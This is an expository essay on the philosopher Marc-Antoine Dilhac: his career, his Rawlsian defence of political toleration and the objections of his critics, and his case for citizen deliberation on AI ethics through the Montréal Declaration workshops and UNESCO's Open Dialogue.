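# Marc-Antoine Dilhac on toleration, public deliberation and the regulation of AI

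## Dilhac's career and the ideas behind the work

Marc-Antoine Dilhac is a political philosopher at the Université de Montréal who works on toleration, democracy and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 he initiated the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a list of ethical principles developed from workshops with citizens and experts. By then he had spent more than a decade studying the moral and cultural disagreements of democratic societies. Both this work and his work on AI address the question of how people who disagree about values can set common rules that all of them have reason to accept.

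Suppose a town wants one day a week when shops close and most people are off work. Christians would pick Sunday, observant Jews need Saturday, many Muslims would like Friday for communal prayer, and plenty of residents have no religious reason to prefer any day. Whichever day the town chooses will suit some ways of life better than others. The weekly rest day is an example from De Briey (2017), *Une théorie politique et faillibiliste de la tolérance*, a long, friendly but critical discussion of Dilhac's work by a philosopher at the University of Namur. The example is simple enough to illustrate most of the ideas Dilhac relies on.

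### From toleration to AI

Dilhac taught philosophy as an assistant at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne from 2003 to 2008 and received his doctorate there in 2009. His dissertation developed a theoretical framework for political toleration in a democracy, according to his author page on La Vie des idées. Toleration in this sense means choosing not to interfere with something one disapproves of, so it differs from indifference, acceptance and respect. His early publications were on related subjects: a 2006 article on two concepts of toleration, a 2007 article on systemic discrimination and equal opportunity, and a 2008 chapter on the dispute between the American philosopher John Rawls and his communitarian critics, who thought liberals neglect the communities that shape people.

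In 2011 Dilhac took up a Banting fellowship, a Canadian postdoctoral award, at CRÉUM, the Université de Montréal's centre for research on ethics. The political philosopher Daniel Weinstock had run the centre for many years, according to CEPS's *Daniel Weinstock*. Weinstock also supervised the fellowship, and its subject was the personal disposition to be tolerant, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Marc Antoine Dilhac*, which is weaker evidence because it is an aggregator's profile. Dilhac's thesis had dealt instead with a tolerant regime. He later succeeded Weinstock as professor at the university. From 2013 he also directed work on ethics and politics at the Centre de recherche en éthique in Montréal, according to the OECD's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*.

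Dilhac held the Canada Research Chair in Public Ethics and Political Theory, a federally funded research professorship, from 2014 to 2019. Daily Nous announced the appointment in *Three Philosophers Awarded New Canada Research Chairs*. The University of Guelph's *Federal Support for U of G Researchers, Including Canada Research Chairs* describes two tiers in the programme, with seven-year chairs for international leaders in a field and five-year chairs for exceptional emerging researchers. Dilhac's five-year term suggests that his chair was the second kind. It supported his research on democracy and toleration, and his book *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?* appeared in its first year. He also started the Montréal Declaration project and chaired its scientific committee during this term, two years before he held a chair in AI.

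That second chair came from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that brings researchers together across disciplines and is funded by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. CIFAR's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* dates his appointment as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair to 2019, under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The chair funded his work on the ethics of AI and attached him to Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded and where researchers build machine-learning systems. Mila's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* lists him as an associate academic member.

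Also in 2019, Dilhac founded Algora Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory for AI ethics and for what it calls a deliberative approach to governing digital technology. The laboratory supplied the staff, facilitators and organisation needed to run public deliberations. In 2020 UNESCO entrusted it with a citizens' deliberation on UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics, and Dilhac led the deliberation as the laboratory's director.

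His other posts brought this work closer to policy. He became co-director of deliberation at OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory that studies the social effects of AI and digital technologies. OBVIA's deliberation team and Algora Lab, in partnership with CIFAR, then produced *Penser l’intelligence artificielle responsable* (in English, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*), a handbook by Dilhac, Mai and colleagues for people who want to hold their own discussions. It has been on the Montréal Declaration website since April 2023. Dilhac also contributed to the AI policy observatory of the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, through its expert network. He joined the Canadian federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, co-chaired its working group on public awareness, and has given evidence to Parliament.

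It is harder to establish which of these posts Dilhac holds in 2026, because institutions seldom correct old biographies. Mila's profile lists him as "currently" in the CIFAR chair but gives the dates 2019–2024 in the same sentence. CIFAR's page, which has a 2025 copyright line, lists him as a chairholder with no end date. A renewal would explain both pages, but neither mentions one, so 2024 is the only end date on record.

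It cannot be confirmed whether Dilhac kept his seat on the Advisory Council. In November 2023 a deputy minister thanked the members for their contributions "throughout the term", according to *Meeting summaries* from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry. This suggests that their mandate was ending, but DeepFest's speaker page *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* still listed him as a member and working-group co-chair for a conference session in March 2024. The government has since rebuilt the Council. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the government had added executives from the AI companies Cohere and AltaML and from the retailer Canadian Tire, while asking Bengio and other researchers to advise on safety. That safety group dates from February 2025, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. The National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister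 Carney launched in October 2026, is a separate body that ISED describes as a complement to the existing ones.

Obvia (formerly written OBVIA) has also appointed new co-leads for its research on ethics, governance and democracy. Directing deliberation is a different job, so these appointments don't show whether Dilhac still holds it. The posts he most likely still holds are his professorship and his Mila membership. His Mila profile lists both, along with a current research intern, but its line about the chair is out of date, so the profile isn't fully reliable.

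### Public ethics and political liberalism

Dilhac's move from toleration to AI looks less abrupt given that he and his co-authors, in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle responsable*, class AI ethics as a branch of public ethics, together with bioethics and environmental ethics. Public ethics, in their sense, is ethics applied to social controversies that need a solution acceptable to people who disagree. Whether I ought to keep the Sabbath is an ethical question that I can answer from my own convictions, but which day the town should close its shops is a question of public ethics, because the answer will govern people who do not share those convictions. An answer that is correct according to one faith may still fail as a solution for the town if people outside that faith cannot accept it.

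The guide that gives this definition has five writers, listed alphabetically, so we can't infer from Dilhac's name coming first who wrote what. The political philosophy behind the definition is easier to attribute, because Dilhac set it out alone in the 2014 book. It belongs to the tradition of Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993) shaped most later debate on the subject.

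Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a religious, moral or philosophical view about what is true or valuable in life as a whole. Catholicism is one, and so is utilitarianism if its followers try to maximise happiness in everything they do. A secular resident of the town may hold one as firmly as the rabbi does. Political liberals accept that free people will keep holding different doctrines, and try to justify their shared institutions without assuming that any of these doctrines is true.

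To justify principles on so little, Rawls uses the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their particular characteristics, so each person knows that they have some conception of a good life but not which one. If the town's residents were behind the veil, someone might propose that the majority may forbid minority worship. Any of them might turn out to belong to the one family that keeps Saturday as its holy day, and a person who takes their own convictions seriously, whatever they are, will not risk them. The residents therefore reject the proposal and choose equal liberty of conscience, which gives each of them the right to live by their own values.

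The argument assumes that people are rational, meaning able to find the means to their ends, and reasonable, meaning that they have a sense of fairness. As De Briey reconstructs Dilhac's reading, both assumptions come from the problem of justice itself and are not claims about how people in fact behave. That problem arises only among people who must cooperate to produce and share resources. They must be rational because a thing counts as a resource only for someone with aims. They must be reasonable because anyone who asks for just terms, instead of letting the stronger party take what it can, already wants principles that everyone could accept. If this works, Dilhac can defend liberty of conscience without relying on a comprehensive doctrine of his own. De Briey doubts that it fully works, since deriving the conditions under which justice becomes a problem is different from deriving the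 principles that solve it.

Dilhac separates the neutral justification of constitutional norms from the drafting of laws for a particular society, where history, private interests and cultural membership cannot be wholly set aside. Liberty of conscience rules out a ban on Saturday worship, but whether shops close on Saturday or Sunday is left to ordinary politics.

Public reason is meant to constrain that politics by requiring people to justify political decisions with reasons that citizens with different comprehensive doctrines can accept. A law making Sunday the day of rest could be justified on the ground that most people already have Sunday free, so families could spend it together. Even someone who would have preferred another day can accept that reason. The law could not be justified on the ground that God commanded rest on Sunday, because the town's Jews, Muslims and atheists have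 no cause to accept it. On De Briey's reading of Dilhac, the requirement applies to judges, elected representatives and ordinary citizens when they speak on matters of justice in public debate, but not to private life. A shopkeeper who thinks Sunday trading sinful may keep that belief and try, within the law, to persuade the neighbours, but may not offer it as the reason for a rule that binds everybody. Critics of Rawls have long complained that this requirement burdens believers more than people whose reasons were already secular, and the rest-day example shows why the complaint has some force.

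### Legitimacy, consultation and deliberation

Public reason rules out some options but not all of them. The town could choose Sunday because it suits the largest number, or it could draw a day by lot, and De Briey mentions both as defensible ways of choosing. If acceptable reasons support several options, some residents will live under a rule they argued against. They need a reason to comply that does not depend on being persuaded.

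That reason is called democratic legitimacy, which a norm has when the way it was made gives people good grounds to accept it. Legitimacy is distinct from correctness. If a wise official chose the best possible rest day by decree, the residents could still fairly object that nobody had asked them. They would have reason to respect even a second-best day if it were chosen through a fair procedure.

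The deliberation guide distinguishes three ways of involving citizens. Consultation collects people's existing opinions on a topic that somebody else has defined, as when a town hall asks residents to tick their preferred rest day on a form and counts the answers. In deliberation, people exchange reasoned arguments to reach a collective decision, and may change their minds. Co-construction involves citizens in the whole process, from devising the result to creating it, so residents might help decide whether the town needs a common rest day at all before anyone compares Saturday with Sunday. One exercise can combine methods. For example, the annexes of a working-group report from the Government of Canada (2022) contain both the method of an opinion survey on AI and the timetable for a series of deliberations.

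*Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), which Dilhac wrote with six co-authors, argues that deliberation adds legitimacy that counting preferences lacks, because it brings decisions closer to citizens' real interests, as opposed to their apparent ones. The distinction comes from Rousseau. A resident filling in a form might tick "Sunday" out of habit, whereas in a discussion she might hear from a nurse who works every Sunday and realise that she really wanted a day off at the same time as her sister, who is also a nurse. Noiseau and colleagues add two conditions for the procedure: participants have equal standing and equal freedom to speak, and the reasons for a decision are known and accessible to everyone. The second condition matters most to residents who were not in the room, because they can at least examine the grounds for the rule they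 have to live under.

According to the guide, deliberation should find common directions, not necessarily consensus, and take account of where opinions diverge and why. The town's residents might stay divided over the day and still agree that no employer should punish a worker for swapping it. According to the article, deliberation should go a little further and produce a collective decision or agreement that emerges from the differences. By that standard, residents who found only a shared direction would still need to agree on a rule for the town.

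The guide's rules for discussion also differ slightly from public reason. Under these rules, participants should treat one another as equals, support their opinions with arguments in public, and not exclude without discussion any opinion held in good faith. The shopkeeper may therefore present the religious case for Sunday and have it heard, whereas Rawls's requirement would keep that case out of the justification for the law. The two are compatible if the discussion is open to every sincere argument but the final rule rests only on reasons that the others can share. Somebody then has to sort the arguments afterwards, and in a workshop that job usually falls to the people who write the report.

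## The argument for political toleration

Dilhac's fullest defence of the idea that common rules need reasons everyone can share is his 2014 book, *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?*, which discusses court cases and public disputes as much as theory. Among philosophers writing in French, Maillard (2015) devoted an eleven-page critical study to it, *Comment justifier la tolérance*, and Santerre (2016) reviewed it for the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, in *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie?*. De Briey, Saada (2015), in *Laïcité et tolérance en démocratie*, and Daoust (2016), in *Tolérance libérale et délibération*, describe its argument in detail. The account of the book below relies on these last three critics, except where Dilhac made the same point in his own articles.

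### From divided citizens to a neutral state

Dilhac starts from a definition of democracy as the ideal of one political society that includes citizens divided by ideology and culture. According to Saada, this ideal rules out excluding anyone without reasons that could withstand public scrutiny.

A society like that needs toleration because many of its members will think their neighbours live badly. Suppose an atheist finds church bells annoying and thinks the religion they serve is false. If she could probably get the council to silence them but doesn't try, she is tolerating them. Toleration requires equal respect for people and their rights, but it leaves everyone free to think poorly of other people's convictions, so nobody has to become a relativist to practise it.

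Dilhac argues that toleration belongs to a regime of equals. He is replying to democrats who dislike the word because kings used to tolerate dissenters and could stop whenever they liked, which can make toleration look like a favour from the strong to the weak. His reply makes more sense on De Briey's reading, in which citizens do the tolerating, in the same public roles in which they owe one another public reasons. They are tolerant when they accept, for good reasons, principles that allow practices and opinions they dislike. An atheist and a priest then put up with each other under the same rules, and neither can withdraw the other's permission. Strictly speaking, the state tolerates nobody, because it should not disapprove of any way of life. Dilhac sometimes writes of tolerant institutions, which De Briey attributes to loose wording.

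Dilhac argues that citizens have reason to accept such principles because everyone has an equal claim to liberty of conscience, the principle that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose. Philosophers call this kind of justification deontological because it bases toleration on people's rights and not on the good it produces. *De la peur à l'intolérance* (Dilhac 2014), a review of a book by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, sets out a similar argument. Nussbaum's premises are that all human beings have equal dignity, that the state must respect it equally, that conscience (the faculty with which people search for meaning) gives them dignity, and that bad conditions can damage this faculty. She concludes that liberty of conscience should be as wide as possible and the same for all. Dilhac finds this justification very convincing and says that the forthcoming book defends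 very similar ideas. The foundations may differ a little, though, since Nussbaum relies on dignity while declining to define it in politics, whereas De Briey reports that Dilhac tries to clear Rawls's theory of its Kantian elements because they are too metaphysical.

The last step is state neutrality, which Dilhac values only as the means to liberty of conscience. It has two main versions. Neutrality of effects requires the state to have no influence on which ways of life people choose or can follow. Dilhac agrees with Rawls that no state could achieve this. A biology syllabus, whatever its purpose, makes some religious beliefs harder to hand down, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure such effects or compensate for them. Neutrality of aims is less demanding and requires only that the state not design its basic institutions to favour or disfavour any comprehensive doctrine.

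Dilhac gives the example of Christine Boutin, a French deputy who brandished a Bible in the National Assembly in 1998 during the debate on the PACS, a civil partnership open to same-sex couples. Under neutrality of aims, Boutin is free to believe that scripture condemns such partnerships, but the state may not refuse them for that reason.

### Truth as a rival foundation

Dilhac spends the first chapter trying to replace an older argument for toleration. It opens with the 1925 trial of John Scopes, whom Tennessee prosecuted for teaching evolution. John Stuart Mill's argument for toleration is more careful than the obvious complaint that the Tennessee law kept pupils from the truth. Mill argues that any of our judgements may be wrong, so whoever silences an opinion may be silencing a truth. Even a plainly false opinion is useful, he adds, because refuting it reminds us why we believe the true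 one. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, gave this fallibilism a scientific form, in which people learn by exposing their claims to refutation.

Dilhac's first objection is that fallibilists idealise politics. Popper's model needs a society of "citizen-scientists", and toleration comes easily in a laboratory because nothing political is at stake there. De Briey replies that fallibilists are describing an ideal, as Rawlsians are. Dilhac himself expects citizens to justify their positions and judge other people's impartially, which real parliaments fail to do. The objection therefore fails as a complaint about realism. A passage that Daoust quotes from the book contains a better version, which is that scientists have settled on a way of discussing things to find the truth, while people in politics are looking for norms that all of them can accept. This version concerns the purpose of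 political discussion, so it would hold even if every politician argued in good faith.

Dilhac also argues that fallibilism would block decisions, because if the grounds for acting are always uncertain, we might wrong other people for bad reasons, and so we could never act. De Briey is rightly surprised by this. The objection fails because fallibilists say that everyone acts under uncertainty and has to take responsibility for it. A council that closes a bridge on an engineer's best estimate may be mistaken, but it would be absurd to keep the bridge open until somebody proved it unsafe.

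The strongest of the four is that defending toleration as a route to truth makes it conditional. If toleration is valuable because it leads to truth, we should give it up wherever intolerance would get us there more reliably. Dilhac sees this risk in Herbert Marcuse's work. Marcuse, a critical theorist, thought that unregulated debate in a consumer society mostly serves those who already dominate it. De Briey replies that Dilhac's own toleration is also conditional, since it stops where speech puts liberty in clear and imminent danger, and that Marcuse appealed to the same kind of danger.

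Both theories have conditions, but different ones. Daoust shows the difference with a thought experiment. Marie and John travel back in time and discover that Jesus never existed. John is shaken and privately suspects that he was wrong, but he goes on professing Christianity in public, harming nobody. If his right to speak depended on whether his speech served the truth, Marie would have some grounds for silencing him, whereas under equal liberty of conscience she has none. A follower of Mill could say that John's error still gives others useful practice in refuting it, but this makes his freedom depend on his usefulness to them. So the objection holds against anyone who bases toleration on truth alone. It is weaker against De Briey's own theory, which provisionally accepts Rawls's principles of justice and gives the state no right to impose a view of the good life.

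The remaining objection is that a politics aimed at truth sharpens conflict and makes it harder for citizens to agree on common norms. De Briey concedes that this objection is the hardest to refute because it depends on facts. He suspects that arguing openly about the good life would strengthen solidarity, and he doubts that people disagree less about justice than about how to live. Côté-Boudreau's *Le libéralisme politique et le pluralisme des conceptions du juste* supports that doubt by comparing libertarians, Rawlsians and strict egalitarians, who disagree even about the basic concepts of justice. Dilhac had reason to take the point seriously, because *Étant donné le pluralisme* (Guérard de Latour and Dilhac, 2013) holds that pluralism itself takes several forms, and the publisher's description lists conceptions of justice alongside values and cultures among the things that divide people.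 Dumitru's *La raison publique* (2005) goes further and argues that keeping questions of knowledge out of public justification neither reduces disagreement nor secures mutual respect.

These arguments don't establish what would happen in a real town. De Briey concedes that avoiding the subject may be the better policy where people treat their convictions as beyond question, but only for a time, because communities that never discuss their differences come to misunderstand one another. The objection seems undecided on the evidence these philosophers offer.

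Daoust's middle position keeps most of what is sound on both sides. He accepts that truth cannot be the basis of the state's toleration, but thinks deliberation needs some standard of reasoning. If the rules exclude certain questions or kinds of argument in advance, participants may conclude that somebody has fixed the result, and harden their views. Daoust borrows his standard from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought professors should not press their politics on students who have to sit and listen. Under this standard, participants must give reasons and face criticism, but they are allowed to be wrong, and nobody has to take part.

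### Offence and danger

A democracy that tolerates everything may help those who want to destroy it. The slogan that toleration means not tolerating the intolerant is also risky, according to the publisher's description of Dilhac's *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?* (2014), because it encourages censorship and marginalizes unpopular groups.

Dilhac tests the limits of toleration using the cartoons of Muhammad published in Denmark in 2005. Many Muslims found them deeply offensive, but according to Saada, Dilhac holds that offence alone does not justify restricting speech. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Peter Singer agreed, and thought consistency also required legalising Holocaust denial. They considered it hypocritical to permit the cartoons while banning denial, and thought the ban excluded deniers from the democratic process.

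Dilhac thinks the case of the cartoons can differ from that of Holocaust denial. Following Rawls, he allows a restriction only when someone's use of liberty reduces the system of liberties that everyone shares, either by undermining the capacities people need for full citizenship or by creating a clear and imminent danger. A Muslim who hates the cartoons can still worship, vote and respond to them. Holocaust denial might be different if it helps to stop Jews from taking part in public life as equals. De Briey adds that even then the restriction is legitimate only while the danger lasts, and that people close to the situation, rather than philosophers, have to judge the danger.

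Saada complains that Dilhac never says what such a danger consists of. French courts use a similarly elastic notion, "public order", increasingly to protect a symbolic order, and such vague terms tend to end up meaning whatever the majority already thinks. The complaint is serious. "Clear and present danger" is an American legal phrase, and Holocaust denial is legal in the United States. If the danger must be imminent, a pamphlet with fifty readers will rarely qualify, and Dworkin and Singer win most of the argument. If a slow loss of equal standing is enough, Muslims could say that years of hostile cartoons have the same effect on them. Dilhac needs a definition that separates the two cases, and the test, as his critics report it, doesn't include one.

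### Culture, exemptions and the rest day

Up to this point Dilhac stays close to Rawls. In the fourth chapter he accepts a communitarian criticism, that Rawls deals with moral disagreement but neglects culture, and turns to the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka. Dilhac adds cultural membership to Rawls's list of primary goods, the rights, opportunities and resources that people need whatever their plans in life. People choose among options made meaningful by a shared language and shared practices that they didn't choose. De Briey gives the example of a woman who puts family before career, a decision that means something different today from what it meant fifty years ago.

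Public institutions inevitably favour some cultures over others, so Dilhac proposes exemptions and reasonable accommodation. "Reasonable accommodation" comes from Canadian law, where it means relaxing a rule for people it would otherwise discriminate against.

Suppose, for example, that a town requires its shops to close on Sunday. A Christian grocer can trade six days a week, but a Jewish grocer who keeps the Sabbath can trade only five, because the shop must also close on Saturday. The law still passes the test of neutral aims, since the council never meant to burden Jews and can defend Sunday as the day that suits most people. An exemption could let shops that close on Saturday open on Sunday. Both grocers would then trade six days and their staff would still get a day off, though the town would lose a little of the common rest it wanted.

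Schooling is a harder case. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, earlier than state law permitted. Dilhac opens the chapter on exemptions with this case. Saada reports that Dilhac defends religious exemptions in general, but doesn't report how he weighs the children's interests. The argument from culture applies on both sides. Amish life gives the children a setting in which their choices make sense, while two more years of school might give them other lives to choose from. Unlike the grocer, the parents are also asking for an exemption that may burden someone else.

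Dilhac argues, in Saada's summary, that the French law of 2004 banning conspicuous religious signs in state schools makes the majority's dress conventions the norm, even though it covers every religion. Small crosses are acceptable, while symbols foreign to the majority culture are not. On this view, France practises the communitarianism it claims to fear. Dilhac's review of Nussbaum adds a test from John Locke: the state must permit for religious reasons whatever it permits for secular ones. Dilhac applies it to the separate French ban on full-face veils, noting that people in Montréal wear balaclavas all winter without frightening anyone. A law that fails this test is itself discriminatory, so an exemption is not enough. Saada agrees with much of this but wonders how accommodation would work in countries without an English-speaking tradition of multiculturalism.

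### De Briey's charge of inconsistency

De Briey points out a tension in Dilhac's argument. In the third chapter, Dilhac rejects neutrality of effects, partly because nobody could design a workable scheme of compensation. In the fourth, he recommends exemptions, which compensate minorities for the effects of laws. If only a law's aims matter, the Jewish grocer has no complaint, because the town did not choose Sunday in order to favour Christians.

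De Briey suggests that Dilhac can avoid the problem by treating cultural membership as a primary good, so that exemptions concern fair access to that good rather than neutrality. Dilhac had already argued something similar in *Brian Leiter, Why Tolerate Religion ?* (2013), a sharp review of the American legal philosopher's book. There he says that an exemption corrects unequal social opportunities for cultural or religious minorities and so does not breach equality. On this view, the state need not make up for every effect of its policies. If Sunday football proves more attractive than the synagogue, the state owes the synagogue nothing. But the grocer who loses a day's trade has a claim, because the law has made it more expensive for her than for her competitors to live by her convictions.

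This is the best answer available, and I think it meets the charge of outright contradiction.

It leaves the practical difficulty of deciding which losses count as lost opportunities. Leiter asks why a Sikh pupil may carry a kirpan, the ritual dagger that the Supreme Court of Canada allowed in a school in 2006, when a farm boy may not carry the knife his father gave him. Dilhac replies that communities form people's identities and give them their context of choice. That explains why groups matter, but it fits uneasily with a theory that began from each individual's liberty of conscience, since an objector with no community also has a conscience.

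*Justice et multiculturalisme libéral* raises a different worry about modelling cultural conflicts on religious ones. It argues that theorists who do this exaggerate the moral disagreement in cultural conflicts, and so make democratic solutions look less possible than they are.

De Briey would rather give up neutrality of aims. He argues that if the state can't avoid favouring some cultures, it should do so after an open debate, and say what the community provisionally takes a good life to be. He would then add collective moral deliberation to Rawls's list of primary goods, since people form and revise their convictions by comparing them with other people's. Some of this deliberation would happen in political institutions and some outside them, much as a mixed economy combines the state and the market. The state could regulate advertising, fund the press and support several religions and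 kinds of school, but it could not force anyone to live by its view, and it would have to encourage challenges to that view. Having a view would also allow the state to be tolerant in the full sense, because it could disapprove of what it tolerates.

Under De Briey's procedure, the town council would debate what a shared day of rest is for, choose one, and still grant the Jewish grocer her exemption. This makes it clearer whose culture has prevailed and gives minorities an occasion to contest the result. It also has a drawback that Dilhac's theory avoids. If the council picks Sunday as part of a public judgement about how to live, it tells the grocer that it thinks less of her way of life, whereas if it picks Sunday because most people are free then, she has only lost a vote about shop hours.

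## The case for public deliberation on AI norms

Dilhac called for public deliberation on AI policy when he gave evidence to the Canadian Parliament about the Montréal Declaration, a team project. His proposal resembles the public debate that De Briey's town council would have to hold before choosing its day of rest. Most institutions that had published AI principles left the text to specialists, but the university also involved the public. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Dilhac gave three reasons for doing so: AI concerns everyone, experts alone cannot settle conflicts of values for a diverse society, and the public will not trust AI without a part in the conversation about it.

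### Why not leave it to experts?

Dilhac says democracy requires that everyone have an opportunity to speak about the deployment of AI. Political theorists call the underlying idea the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is a matter for engineers, but it doesn't show that people should have their say in workshops. Interest rates affect everyone too, and many democracies leave them to a central bank. A defender of Parliament could accept Dilhac's premise and answer that citizens already speak through elections. And since only a few hundred people can attend a series of workshops, the participants need some claim to speak for everyone else.

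*The Right to AI* (2025), by researchers at the Université de Montréal and Mila, turns the same idea into a right of every affected person and community to shape, criticise and govern AI. A few public events would not satisfy this right. The researchers warn that participation can range from token consultation to real power.

The argument about values is closest to Dilhac's work on toleration. In one scenario from the Montréal workshops, Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, lives at home with a robot called Vigilo. It prepares her pills and talks to her, and her family can check every interaction at any time. An engineer can estimate how often Vigilo gets the pills wrong, and a doctor can judge whether Soline would be safer in a care home. Neither has been trained to decide how much privacy she should give up for safety, and families with different ideas of what children owe their parents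 will disagree about it. So experts have no special authority to rank values for other people. A room of citizens doesn't automatically have that authority either, because a majority in a workshop can override a minority's values as easily as a committee can.

Dilhac still gives experts a large role. They may clarify the ethical issues and establish the conditions for a rational debate, but they must design solutions together with citizens and the other parties concerned. This leaves experts with more influence than it might seem, because whoever writes the story about Soline decides whether the group discusses who sees her data or why no human carer was available.

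The team's deliberation guide, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, adds an argument about knowledge. Nobody can measure all the effects of such a complex technology, so society needs the expertise of users and affected people as well as that of scientists. A night nurse, for example, might supply a fact that everybody else had missed. A workshop can serve this purpose even if it is quite small, as long as its participants are varied. But the team accepts that deliberation needs a large number of participants, as well as a wide variety, to add legitimacy.

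Dilhac told Parliament that only a participative process can sustain public trust, though participation is not enough by itself. This is a strong factual claim, and it does not hold for every technology. People board aircraft without having discussed aviation standards, because they rely on inspectors and a long safety record. Participation may matter more for AI while inspectors and safety records are scarce.

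The weaker claim that deliberation can increase trust has better support. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes an essay by Alice Siu on Stanford's online deliberation platform. Organisers used the platform for a project on Canadian foreign policy and a forum run by Meta, and these deliberations changed opinions and increased trust in democratic processes. But trust in democracy differs from trust in AI. Dilhac also describes public trust as necessary for deploying AI, which raises the question of what a workshop should do if its members conclude that a system doesn't deserve their trust.

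### Making the Montréal Declaration

Before the workshops began, a group of specialists in ethics, law, public policy and AI proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The workshops had three stages, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. First, Dilhac and his scientific co-director, the design professor Christophe Abrassart, had the job of explaining what AI is, what ethical problems it raises and what they expected of the participants. Next, groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed a short story about a plausible use of AI in 2025. The stories covered education, health, smart cities, justice and work. Finally, each group recommended ways to address the problems it had found.

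In the education scenario, an AI called AlterEgo helps a primary school teacher by detecting children with learning disabilities. Participants asked who could see the data and whether a child would carry the same profile through every year of school. They proposed digital literacy training for staff, pupils and parents. Another group discussed a couple whose smart refrigerator and watches send data about their diet and sleep to their health insurer. That group wanted Quebec to overhaul its Consumer Protection Act and give users the right to configure connected objects.

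Abrassart, not Dilhac, led the work on deliberation. According to the Montréal Declaration's credits, a scientific team wrote the text, drawing on the citizens' consultation and on talks with experts and stakeholders. The team was mostly academics, but it included Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. Dilhac told Parliament that companies must stop wanting to write ethical principles "instead of citizens and experts". One member out of more than a dozen hardly amounts to companies doing so, but it does mean that industry had a member on the writing team while ordinary participants did not.

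The guide's standard is to involve citizens throughout. "Co-construction" overstates their role in the Declaration by that standard, because specialists chose the first values and a scientific team wrote the final text. The guide is more accurate when it describes the Declaration as the product of a deliberative process that "informed the work of experts".

The published counts of events differ. The university's account gives 15 workshops over three months, whereas Dilhac told Parliament about more than 20 events over eight months, mostly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels. A leaflet from Université de Montréal (2018) explains most of the difference. It gives about 15 workshops in three months, but the process was only halfway through by then, and more activities followed that autumn. Dilhac was also counting public events and seminars. The number of participants is harder to explain.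 The leaflet already gives more than 500, including experts and stakeholders, and the later accounts give the same figure. Either the total leaves out the autumn events, or those events drew few new people, or nobody updated the figure.

By the launch in December 2018, the seven values had become ten principles. Well-being, autonomy, democracy and responsibility remained, and privacy became "privacy and intimacy". Equity replaced justice. Solidarity, the inclusion of diversity, prudence and sustainable development were new. Knowledge no longer had its own heading, but part of it was kept under democratic participation, where the Declaration calls for people to have the skills to deliberate on systems that significantly affect them.

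On this evidence, it is easier to credit participants with policy ideas than with the new list of principles. The university says that the Declaration "was enriched" after the process, but this does not show that the participants caused the changes. They plausibly influenced some of them. The group discussing Soline, for example, asked whether she would really want her family to know everything about her, which is a worry about intimacy more than about data security. But the university's examples of proposals are mostly public policies, such as the consumer law and open-source algorithms for health, and none of them is for a principle of prudence or sustainability. The education group's proposal even supports knowledge, a value that no longer has its own heading.

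In *Responsible AI*, Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill University and an outside critic of the process, complains that the accessible public record doesn't establish exactly who took part, what information reached the people leading the consultation, or how far participants could dissent. (Her figure of two years of consultations is too high, since the university began the process in November 2017 and Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the duration as just over a year.) These omissions are serious because Dilhac's case for legitimacy depends on people who didn't take part being able to examine how the group reached its conclusions.

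Raso also objects that the team lacked scholars from fields that have long criticised technology, such as race studies, disability studies and media studies. The credits somewhat weaken this objection, because they list a diversity coordinator, a patient coordinator, a specialist in industrial relations and a doctoral student in communication. But some of these people were only consulted, and nobody is listed as a specialist in race or disability.

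Her objection to the scenarios is harder to answer. She thinks the consultations focused on future problems and abstract hypotheticals when they could have examined tools already in use, such as facial recognition and border security systems. Dilhac looks ahead because he thinks society should act before the digital infrastructure is complete and leaves little room for change. A story also gives people with no experience of AI something to discuss. But someone who was wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm knows things that people can't learn from a story about 2025, and the method would work just as well with a real case.

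### The Open Dialogue on UNESCO's draft

The Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (ODAI) applied the Montréal method to a draft that was already much more developed. An expert group appointed by UNESCO had published the draft, which contained 58 policy recommendations, in May 2020. UNESCO then sought comments through an online survey, regional and national consultations, and Algora Lab's deliberation. Because of the pandemic, the organisers moved most of the discussions online. The workshops ran from 15 July to 10 August 2020, according to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020).

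In all, 611 people from 54 countries took part, in two different formats. Noiseau and colleagues report that 287 people attended 37 workshops of two hours and 45 minutes, designed for eight to ten participants each. The other 324 joined 11 "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar that lasted about two hours and averaged almost 30 people. The organisers concede that the shorter format let people express opinions without fully allowing them to revise their preferences or reach a common decision, so more than half of the participants did something closer to consultation than to deliberation.

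Local facilitators helped recruit participants, led the discussions and wrote the summaries. The ODAI team trained them individually and gave them illustrated scenarios on themes such as education, access to data and the environment. In the workshops, participants asked whether each recommendation was sufficient to deal with the main ethical questions in the scenario, relevant to that use of AI, and applicable in the particular context.

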